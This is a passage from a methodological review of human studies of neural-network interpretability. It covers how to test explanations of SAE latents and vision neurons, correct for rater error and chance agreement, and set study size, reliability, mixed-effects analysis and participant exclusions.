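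When the test was applied to latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B, 82 (6%) of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored this low by chance. A latent that responds to 70% of similar texts in the long run has a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. But it would almost never respond to two or fewer, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the 23.

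The language model might instead have written poor imitations, so the researchers had human raters check. In each of 102 trials, raters saw several examples for a latent and one further text, without knowing where it came from. In 62 trials the further text was an imitation that had failed to activate the latent, in 24 it was a genuine activating text, and in 16 it was a text written for a different latent. Raters called 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine texts, and rated all 16 texts for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

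People were therefore almost as ready to accept texts that did not activate the latent as texts that did. In a yes/no task with these texts, they would have made many false alarms, which would not have shown up in a study that used only activating texts.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and excluded about 80% of them for being rare or for often failing to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Most of the remaining latents responded to similar texts. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger.

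### Rare concepts and mistaken raters

Once a study includes inputs without the concept, raters' mistakes matter much more. To measure the error rate, Oikarinen and colleagues asked nine online workers to label each image for concepts with clear meanings, such as lizard. The workers' answers differed from the dataset's labels 13% of the time.

Suppose a concept appears in 1% of 10,000 images, and a rater judges whether each image contains it with a 13% error rate. The rater correctly says yes to 87 of the 100 images that contain the concept and wrongly says yes to 1,287 of the other 9,900. The rater is right about 87% of the images, but only 6% of the yeses are correct. Even if a unit responded to exactly this concept, so that the explanation was perfect, the correlation between the rater's labels and the unit's activation would be only 0.21.

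Mistakes of this kind make a good explanation look bad, but they have little effect on scores in the usual study. If all the images a rater sees contain the concept, a 13% error rate lowers the score by only 13 points. Researchers who test an explanation more thoroughly will therefore get much lower scores, which aren't comparable with those from the usual study.

The calculation assumes that raters are equally likely to miss a lizard and to see one that isn't there. If false positives are rarer than misses, the problem is smaller. Some of the 13% may also come from the dataset's labels, since ImageNet gives each photograph a single label even if it shows several things.

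Several raters can judge each image, but the researcher still has to combine their answers. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which takes account of how common the concept is. If β is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has looked at it, η is the error rate, and y of m raters say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2y-m}$$

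With a 13% error rate, each yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same amount. For a concept found in 1% of images, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two yeses and a no raise them to 6.7 to 99, a probability of 6%. Three yeses raise them to about 300 to 99, a probability of 75%.

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Probability if 1% of images contain the concept | Probability if 50% do |
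|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | no | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 1 of 3 | no | 0.15% | 13% |
| 2 of 3 | yes | 6% | 87% |
| 3 of 3 | yes | 75% | 99.7% |

A majority vote treats the last two rows alike, which is reasonable for a common concept but not for a rare one. Among the 10,000 images, a majority of three raters would correctly say yes to 95 and wrongly say yes to about 458. If the study required all three to say yes, it would have 66 correct yeses and about 22 wrong ones.

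These probabilities are too optimistic when raters make the same mistakes. If a photograph shows a convincing rubber lizard, all three raters may say yes, so the third answer adds little to the first.

When Oikarinen and colleagues gave every image the same starting probability of 1%, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, and slightly better with more answers. The fivefold saving they report came from using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability. The result therefore mixes human and machine judgement, which is fine for scoring an explanation but less suitable as evidence about what people can see.

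### Five ways of explaining neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues used these methods to compare explanations of 100 neurons from each of two vision models. For each pair of neuron and explanation, two raters judged each of 90 images, at a total cost of $0.72. The study covered 1,000 pairs and cost $720.

| Method | ResNet-50, same starting probability | ResNet-50, SigLIP's estimate | ViT-B/16, same starting probability | ViT-B/16, SigLIP's estimate |
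|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

The numbers are average correlations. Linear Explanations came first in every column. It was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, although the study limited it to one concept per neuron. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write more detailed explanations, and Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these did worse because they focus on the strongest activations. Such explanations can describe the top images very accurately but be too specific for the rest, so the usual rating study would favour the explanations that scored worse in this one.

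The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than it looks. The tested version learned its explanations from SigLIP, which also helped choose the images and supplied the starting probabilities in two of the columns. In the columns without SigLIP's probabilities, Linear Explanations leads the next method by 0.021 and 0.028, less than twice the standard error of either score. Describe-and-Dissect also drops from second place to third on ResNet-50 when SigLIP's probabilities are used.

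### Feeling that one understands

A rater's impression of a unit can be wrong even when the examples are well chosen. In Colin and colleagues' study of six vision models, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings, although its features scored at or near the bottom. Average confidence for all six models was between 3.38 and 3.68 on a five-point scale. Other researchers had treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

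Colin and colleagues report that confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with fit and 0.30 with agreement. These figures presumably describe individual features, because the average scores of the six models give rank correlations of only 0.26 and −0.20. If so, a description given with confidence is somewhat more likely to be a good one, but a model whose features people describe confidently isn't necessarily easier to understand. The models also differ so little in average confidence that a few participants who rate generously could change their order.

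Impressions also vary between people, as Borowski and colleagues found with synthetic images. In their second experiment, participants rated how intuitive the images seemed before and after the main task, which gave them many trials with feedback. The ratings did not change significantly for two of the three channels rated, and improved slightly for the third. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought, and some found the synthetic images exhausting.

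People's impressions can understate or overstate their understanding, so researchers should also collect predictions from the same participants, which adds very little work. Researchers can then report how often participants are right when they say they are very confident. This shows how far to trust participants' confidence on units that nobody has tested.

### Hiding where a feature came from

Researchers who rate the output of their own method have a reason to look harder for a pattern in it. Blinding removes that reason by hiding which method produced each unit. Bricken and colleagues had one author score 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons in a small language model, without knowing which were which. The scoring guide covered how confident the rater was in an explanation of the unit, how well the explanation fitted the activations, how specific it was, and whether it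 accounted for the unit's effect on the model's next word.

The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Such a large gap is hard to attribute to bias, although the blinding may have been imperfect. An author who has spent months looking at latents may recognise one from how its activations look on screen. The bigger weakness is that the result depends on one person's idea of a good explanation.

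Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) designed a new kind of SAE that reconstructs activations better than a standard one with the same number of active latents. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, they used a blinded study to test whether its latents were also easier to understand than a standard SAE's. Five raters judged 150 latents from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. The raters saw the latents in random order and weren't told which SAE or layer each came from. For each latent, they wrote an explanation if they found one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

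The analysis paired each latent from the new SAE with one from the same part of the same model in the standard SAE that the same rater had judged, so a generous rater raised both scores equally. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new SAE's latents scored 0.13 points higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060). The researchers concluded only that these latents were at least comparable to the standard SAE's.

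Small biases matter in a comparison this close. If the raters had known which latents came from the new SAE and had rated one in ten of them a step higher, the difference would have grown from 0.13 to 0.23 and looked like clear evidence of an improvement. Neither team repeated its ratings without blinding, so we don't know how large such a bias would have been. The blinding had one gap. Because of a technical problem, raters judged latents from one model's attention layers separately, so they could tell where those latents came from, but not which kind of SAE had produced them.

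Both studies asked raters to come up with an explanation and then judge it. This keeps raters from being influenced by someone else's explanation, which can make them notice the examples that fit and overlook the rest. But it means that raters judge their own explanations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also told raters to pay particular attention to the strongest activations, so blinding did not reduce the inflation in ratings caused by focusing on those examples.

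It is better to have one person write the explanation and another use it. The second person can see the unit's examples with four explanations, three of which belong to other units, and choose the one that fits. They will pass over a vague explanation for a more precise one, or find that it fits several units equally well. The score also has a known chance level of 25%. The three wrong explanations should come from similar units, or the choice will be too easy.

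### Comparing with a random network

A high score means little without knowing what a unit would score if the network had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent.

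In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The researchers also tested a trained model, replacing each word in its input with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

Random networks can produce understandable latents because each word normally enters the network in the same form, and random layers don't erase the differences between words. An SAE can still find a latent that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different words. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as expected if those layers represent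 more abstract things.

A person can be right about a latent that responds only to particular words even if the network has learned nothing, as with the colour-dependent units of an untrained ResNet-50. Studies should therefore report how many of their latents are of this kind and score them separately.

People may be able to tell the latents of a trained network from those of a randomized one. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model, trained an SAE on the result, and examined its latents. Many responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. But they knew the network was random. Heap and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of people. A blinded comparison by human raters would be more informative than either study.

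Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 2B normally and others with some part kept at or near its random starting values. On an automated test, normal latents scored 0.90 on average, while latents whose directions had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.88.

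That comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the directions could still move by up to 37 degrees and training could freely adjust the part of the SAE that decides when each latent is active. In a stricter version, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stayed completely random, and only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The test was also easy, since half the texts activated the latent and the other half were random texts that didn't. With harder texts, the normal SAE's lead might have been larger. Still, a score of 0.90 on this test isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned good directions.

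Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare latents from vision models with attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. A larger SAE scores higher even without training, because it has more latents that could match an attribute by accident. They therefore subtract a baseline, the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also change a single attribute in a picture, for instance from a plain belly to a striped one, and check whether the matching latents respond.

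Human studies can mix in units from a random network and sets of random inputs as controls, without telling the raters. If raters call 70% of the real latents interpretable but also 33% of the random sets, readers need both numbers. The random sets show how readily raters see patterns in anything, and the random units show how much of the score comes from patterns already in the data.

### What ratings are still good for

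Ratings are a quick way to choose which units to study and to collect ideas about them. If ten people look at a latent and write "units of measurement", the researcher has a hypothesis and knows which near misses to include in a prediction test. Ratings are less useful for deciding which units to drop. Ben found channel 212 obscure but still predicted every query correctly, so it is worth testing a few low-rated units too.

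Blinded, paired ratings can also compare two methods, as in the study of the new SAE. Most sources of inflation then affect both methods' scores, so the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. This works only if both scores are inflated equally, which is doubtful when one method was designed to explain the strongest activations and the other to explain the whole range.

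People are most reliable when they rate the input rather than the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues asked raters whether a photograph contained a ground beetle, and Tian and colleagues asked whether a new text resembled a set of examples. Raters could answer both questions without judging how interpretable anything was, and both studies could check the raters against cases with known answers.

Sometimes people's impressions matter in themselves. If people find a display of synthetic images exhausting, they may stop using it even if it helps them predict activations well, and researchers can only learn that it is exhausting by asking them.

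## Agreement between raters and the size of a study

If two people both call a feature interpretable, their verdict seems more trustworthy than one person's impression. But how much more depends on how readily they call anything interpretable. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 features, and each calls 90 of them interpretable:

| | Rater 2: interpretable | Rater 2: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
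| Rater 1: interpretable | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1: not interpretable | 8 | 2 |

The raters agree on 84 features. If each had picked 90 features at random, they would both have said yes to about 81 and no to about 1, so they would have agreed on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the observed agreement, p with subscript o, with the agreement expected by chance, p with subscript e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.11$$

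A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, because Rater 2 rejected only two of the ten features that Rater 1 rejected. The κ is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.36.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when both raters say yes equally often, κ equals the probability that the second rater copies the first rather than answering independently. A κ of 0.11 is what we would expect if the second rater copied about one answer in nine.

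Two raters who say yes at different rates can't reach a κ of 1. If one calls 90% of features interpretable and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 70% of features, which caps κ at 0.29. If one rater says yes to every feature and the other doesn't, κ is 0.

κ also depends on the mix of features. Suppose two raters are each right about 90% of features, whether or not the feature is interpretable, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of features in any sample. Their κ is 0.64 if half the features are interpretable but only 0.25 if 95% are. Researchers should therefore report the raw agreement and each rater's share of yeses as well as κ, and shouldn't compare κ between studies with very different samples.

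In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 SAE features, with a rating of at least 4 counting as a pass. They agreed on 92.5% of features, with a κ of 0.826. Chance agreement must have been about 57%, so they rejected a substantial share of the features, unlike the two raters in the table. But with three disagreements in 40 features, the true κ could plausibly be between about 0.6 and nearly 1.

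### More raters and graded answers

Cohen's κ suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. Other data need other statistics:

| Data | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's κ |
| Two raters, ordered ratings such as 1 to 5 | Weighted κ |
| Any number of raters, with some answers missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical ratings, especially if the study will average them | Intraclass correlation |

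Weighted κ penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *From Input to Output* uses quadratic weights, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the average disagreement between answers about the same item (D with subscript o) with the average disagreement between answers drawn from the whole study (D with subscript e):

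$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Any mismatch between categories counts as a disagreement of 1, and the disagreement between numerical ratings is their squared difference. Krippendorff's alpha suits online studies in which each person judges only some of the units.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions, and papers should state which one they use. ICC(1,1) gives the reliability of a single rating when different people judge different items, and ICC(1,n) gives the reliability of the average of n ratings. ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same people judge every item, and it counts a difference in leniency as disagreement. The single and average versions are related by

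$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,n) = \frac{n\,\mathrm{ICC}(1,1)}{1 + (n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}(1,1)}$$

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.77. A paper that reports only the second figure makes its raters look more consistent than they individually are. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares a language-based method with human judgements of word meaning, reports both, with eight ratings for each item.

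The share of ratings that fall within one point of each other can also overstate agreement. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators scored qualities such as comprehensibility and faithfulness. On average, pairs of scores matched exactly 32% of the time and fell within one point 78% of the time. Two people choosing at random among three neighbouring points would get nearly the same results (33% and 78%), so these percentages are no evidence of agreement. ICC(2,1) was only 0.066 and Krippendorff's alpha 0.021, which the paper attributes to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently. The researchers could test this explanation by subtracting each evaluator's average score and checking whether agreement improves.

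### When raters share a shortcut

κ corrects for chance, but not for mistakes that raters have in common, such as all taking channel 212 for a detector of striped fabric.

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for shared strategies in their occlusion study, where participants chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activated a channel more strongly. Five people in each condition answered the same set of 18 trials, so the researchers could calculate κ for every pair of participants, within and between conditions. They also treated several simple rules as participants. Under one of these, the saliency rule, the answer was the copy whose patch covered the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look in photographs.

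Average κ values reached at most about 0.40, which corresponds to making the same choice in roughly 70% of trials. The highest values were between participants and the saliency rule. That rule uses no information about the channel, so much of the agreement between participants could come from a shared sense of which part of a photograph matters. The researchers point out that the network may also have learned to respond to the parts of a picture that attract people's attention. In that case, participants who followed saliency would often answer correctly, but this would not show that they had understood the channel.

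Participants who saw ordinary photographs as references agreed more with one another in their choices than those who saw synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use familiar images more consistently. But accuracy hardly differed between the two groups.

People can also agree simply because they are often right. Two participants who are each right 67% of the time and make independent mistakes will choose the same copy in 56% of trials. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) removes this effect by applying κ to whether each person was right or wrong and calculating chance agreement from their accuracies. The resulting measure, error consistency, shows whether two people, or a person and a network, fail on the same trials.

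Error consistency is informative only when both participants make mistakes. If only one does, it is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined. A low value can therefore come from two excellent participants. Klein and colleagues recommend tasks on which people are right about 75% of the time, and never more than 90%.

They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per participant or model, because the confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. With only 18 trials, the standard error of a single pair's κ is about 0.2. Averages over many pairs, like those in the occlusion study, are much more precise, but less precise than they would be if the pairs were independent, because each person belongs to several pairs.

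### The reliability of a unit's score

In prediction tasks, a unit's score is usually the share of answers that were correct. Suppose people would get channel 212 right 80% of the time in the long run. With 30 independent answers, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 0.07. With three answers it is 0.23, and the channel has a 51% chance of a perfect score. A list of "fully understood" units based on three answers each would consist largely of units that got perfect scores by chance.

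Reliability measures how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between units. If the units' true scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and each unit gets n answers, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \dfrac{m(1-m)-\tau^2}{n}}$$

The second term in the denominator is the noise from the limited number of answers. If the mean is 0.8 and the spread is 0.12, reliability is 0.75 with 30 answers per unit and 0.23 with three.

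Researchers don't know τ in advance, but they can estimate reliability from the data with a split-half check. They randomly divide the participants into two groups, calculate each unit's score in both, and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half contains only half the answers, so they convert the correlation r to the reliability of the full data with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full scores is 0.75. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies judgements of whether images look authentic, averages the correlation over many random splits so that the result doesn't depend on a single split.

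If both halves of the participants saw the same query photographs, a unit with a misleading photograph will score low in both halves and look reliably hard. To find out whether a score would hold for other photographs, the researcher should also divide the photographs between the halves. The data from Zimmermann and colleagues' nine-model comparison would allow this, because each unit's 30 answers came from ten sets of images, with three people answering for each set.

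Noise also weakens correlations. The correlation we can expect to observe between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

Suppose a noise-free automated measure has a true correlation of 0.90 with how well people understand units. With 30 answers per unit, its expected correlation with the human scores is 0.78. With three answers, it is 0.43, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the measure is poor. The square root of the human scores' reliability is called the noise ceiling, because even a perfect predictor can't be expected to exceed it. The Machine Interpretability Score nearly reached the ceiling that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for the nine-model data.

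A high rate of matching answers doesn't guarantee a high correlation between scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task as a language model, predicting activations for 30 SAE latents. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the scores correlated at only 0.74. This can happen when most latents have similar scores, because a few mismatches then change their order. *C²R* presents both figures as support for using the model as a judge, but the correlation matters more for comparing latents.

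### More units or more answers per unit

Suppose a researcher can afford 2,400 responses and wants to estimate how well people understand the units of a network on average. If units are a random sample from the network, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{U} + \frac{m(1-m)-\tau^2}{U\,n}}$$

where U is the number of units. The first term is the error from having tested only some of the units. The second is the error from having a limited number of answers, and it depends only on the total, U × n. With a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.12, the options compare as follows:

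| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error of the network's average | Standard error for one unit | Reliability of unit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 240 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Testing 800 units with three answers each, instead of 80 units with 30, cuts the margin of error for the difference between two networks from about 4.3 percentage points to 2.5. Going from 800 units to 2,400 hardly reduces it further. But a researcher who wants to know which units people understand, or to validate an automated measure, needs reliable scores for individual units, so the first row is the better choice.

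Testing more units can also require more preparation. Once the researcher has run the dataset through the network, finding photographs that activate a unit takes almost no further work. Synthetic images take longer to generate, and in the nine-model comparison each batch took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

Colin and colleagues ran a pilot study on this trade-off before testing six vision models. They collected judgements of 80 neurons from DINOv2, which gave an average score of 0.5555. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of data from the pilot and recorded how much the average varied:

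| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all answers | 0.0291 |
| 30 units, all answers | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all answers | 0.0057 |
| All 80 units, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.0376 |
| All 80 units, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.0278 |
| All 80 units, 10 images, 1 trial | 0.0083 |

They concluded that the number of units matters more than the number of repetitions. The formula supports this, but the pilot is weaker evidence than it seems because the alternatives it compared used different amounts of data. All the answers for sixty units make up three-quarters of the data, while one trial on one image for every unit makes up less than a tenth.

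The figures in the first three rows also understate the error for the whole network. They closely match the errors expected when units are drawn without replacement from a fixed set of 80 whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.098. The average of 60 units drawn this way must be close to the average of all 80, because the 60 units are included in both. For generalising to DINOv2's other neurons, the standard error with 60 units is 0.098/√60, or 0.013, more than twice the figure in the table. With all 80 units, the procedure would give an error of zero, but the true figure is about 0.011.

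Zimmermann and colleagues chose the size of the nine-model comparison by power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a given difference. In their pilot, two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 between units. They needed 86 units per network to have a 95% chance of detecting such a difference at a strict significance level of 0.01. They used 84, so that 30 answers per unit would divide evenly among 63 people with 40 trials each. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many units. The pilot's participants were the study's first authors and their lab colleagues, so online participants may well give noisier answers than those used in the calculation.

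### Analysing answers that aren't independent

The simplest analysis pools all the trials and treats the answers as independent. For 2,400 answers with 80% correct, this gives a standard error of 0.008. If those answers consist of 30 for each of 80 units, the true standard error is about 0.016, because answers about the same hard unit tend to be wrong together. The 2,400 answers give about as much information on the network's average as 665 independent ones. A 95% confidence interval from the pooled analysis would miss the true average about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

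Testing more units doesn't remove the need for enough participants, because people differ too. If participants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.08 and 60 people answer 40 trials each, the standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.019 for the design with 80 units and from 0.009 to 0.014 for the one with 800. Recruiting 120 people for 20 trials each would lower the standard error of the 800-unit design to 0.011.

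A mixed-effects model accounts for all these sources of variation together. For correct and incorrect answers, a typical version is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + a_{\text{participant}} + b_{\text{unit}} + c_{\text{image}}$$

P is the probability of a correct answer, and the left side is its log odds. In a comparison of two networks, x is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so β₁ is the difference in log odds between them. If the second network raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, the odds rise from 3 to 4, and β₁ is log(4/3), or 0.29. The random effects a, b and c have a separate value for each participant, unit and set of images, and the model estimates how widely these values vary. The standard error of β₁ then accounts for how the result would vary across samples of people, units and images.

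Researchers usually treat participants as a random sample but often forget to do the same for stimuli. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that stimuli need random effects whenever the researcher could have chosen others, and that recruiting more participants doesn't solve the problem. Even if a thousand people judge the same ten units, we learn very little about the rest of the network.

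Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared three methods of highlighting the pixels that matter to a network that recognises emotions. Each of 62 people gave 300 answers as the same few photographs of angry or happy faces were gradually uncovered. The resulting 18,600 answers are plenty for comparing the methods on those faces, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would do on other faces.

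Every participant in that study used all three methods, so a generous or careless person affected the results for all three alike. But people may apply what they learn from one method to the next. Assigning each person to a single condition, as in the occlusion study, avoids this. It takes more people, but other researchers can later add a new condition without repeating the old trials. When each participant sees several conditions, the model should also let the effect of the condition vary between people. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) does this for the factors in its learning experiments.

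Random effects are sometimes negligible, though researchers can't know this before fitting the model. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), participants judged whether poems were by a person or an AI, and the statistical model included random effects for participants and poems. Both had an estimated spread of effectively zero, so including them made no difference.

Colin and colleagues ran a binomial test on pooled trials from their control with uninformative references. If variation between units and people doubled the standard error, as it roughly does in the example above, ResNet-50's baseline of 60.0% would still be clearly above chance, but ViT-B/32's 53.6% would no longer differ significantly from chance. The finding that people can beat chance by elimination therefore looks secure for ResNet-50 but less secure for ViT-B/32.

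With only a handful of raters, a mixed-effects model can't estimate how much people differ, and recent studies of SAE features often have that few. *From Input to Output* had two raters and *C²R* had three. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models rate images for 100 features. That is a reasonable sample of an SAE's features, but four is a very small sample of people, and the AI raters don't compensate for that.

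Researchers can also check a ranking by resampling. They draw participants and units at random with replacement, recalculate every network's score, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the order changes. Klein and colleagues resampled trials in this way for 52 vision models that earlier researchers had ranked by error consistency with people. Each model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours', but people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any model.

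### Practice, catch trials and exclusions

Participants need some practice, because few have thought about what a part of a neural network responds to. Participants in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) completed ten trials with hand-crafted features before the main task. Hand-crafted examples can teach the task without revealing anything about the units in the study. If participants keep receiving feedback after practice, the analysis should include the trial number, since they may continue to improve. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found a significant difference in accuracy between participants who received feedback and those who didn't.

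Online studies also need ways to detect people who click without looking. The nine-model comparison had unusually thorough checks. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. They then excluded anyone who

- needed too many attempts to get all the practice trials right
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- got more than one of the five catch trials wrong
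- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the query in the same position in over 90% of trials

The paper gives the limit on practice attempts as two in one place and three in another, so anyone repeating the study would need to settle which is correct.

Catch trials alone are a weak filter when there are only two options. Someone who clicks at random has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right. In the occlusion study, where the rule was two out of three, the chance was 50%. Practice requirements make both filters much stricter.

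About 76,000 of the 133,310 responses in the nine-model comparison passed every check. Of the 57,310 that failed, 10,570 failed only because a technical problem had let some workers take part more than once. The other failures made up 35% of all responses. Colin and colleagues excluded only about 14% of participants from their study of six models.

Excluding people who don't pay attention makes the data more accurate, but excluding people who fail the practice trials can also remove those who try hard and find the task difficult. Suppose half the participants have a true accuracy of 85% and a 90% chance of passing practice, while the other half have an accuracy of 65% and a 40% chance of passing. The average accuracy is 75% for all participants but 79% for those who pass. The higher figure is correct for people who can pass the practice trials, but it overstates how well people in general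 understand the units.

Screening can also distort a comparison if it differs between conditions. In the occlusion study, participants with references had to repeat blocks of four practice trials until they got all four right, with at most five attempts. Participants without references didn't have to, because their practice trials had no obvious answer. Some of the apparent benefit of references could therefore come from removing weaker participants only from the groups that saw them. Even when the rule is the same for everyone, if practice is harder with synthetic images than with photographs, it will remove more people from the synthetic group, and those who remain will be more capable.

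Excluding people for low accuracy in the main task is even riskier. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations* dropped participants who scored below 50%, which reduced one of its groups from 98 to 91. In a forced-choice study with 40 trials, the same rule would raise the average accuracy of people who were guessing from 50% to about 56%, because it would remove only the unlucky ones.

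*Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), which tests explanations of why models misjudge depth in photographs, by contrast kept all five of its raters, because low practice scores were not a criterion for exclusion, and reported the scores. Two of the raters, both authors, matched the reference answers on only 50% and 55% of 20 practice items. Removing them would have hidden a useful sign that the task may have unclear categories or a faulty answer key, since two of its own designers found it this hard.

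It is safer to base exclusions on signs of inattention that have little to do with understanding, such as impossibly fast answers or failing to follow an instruction to click on the left. Researchers should fix the rules before collecting data, apply them equally to every condition, and report the main result with and without the excluded participants. Zimmermann and colleagues published the rejected responses from the nine-model comparison along with the rest, so anyone can check how much the exclusions changed the scores.

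Exclusions raise the cost of a study, because participants should be paid even if their data are unusable. The nine-model comparison cost around $12,000 including fees, or about 16 cents per usable response. At that rate, the 2,400 responses in the plan above would cost about $380, whether they covered 80 units or 800.
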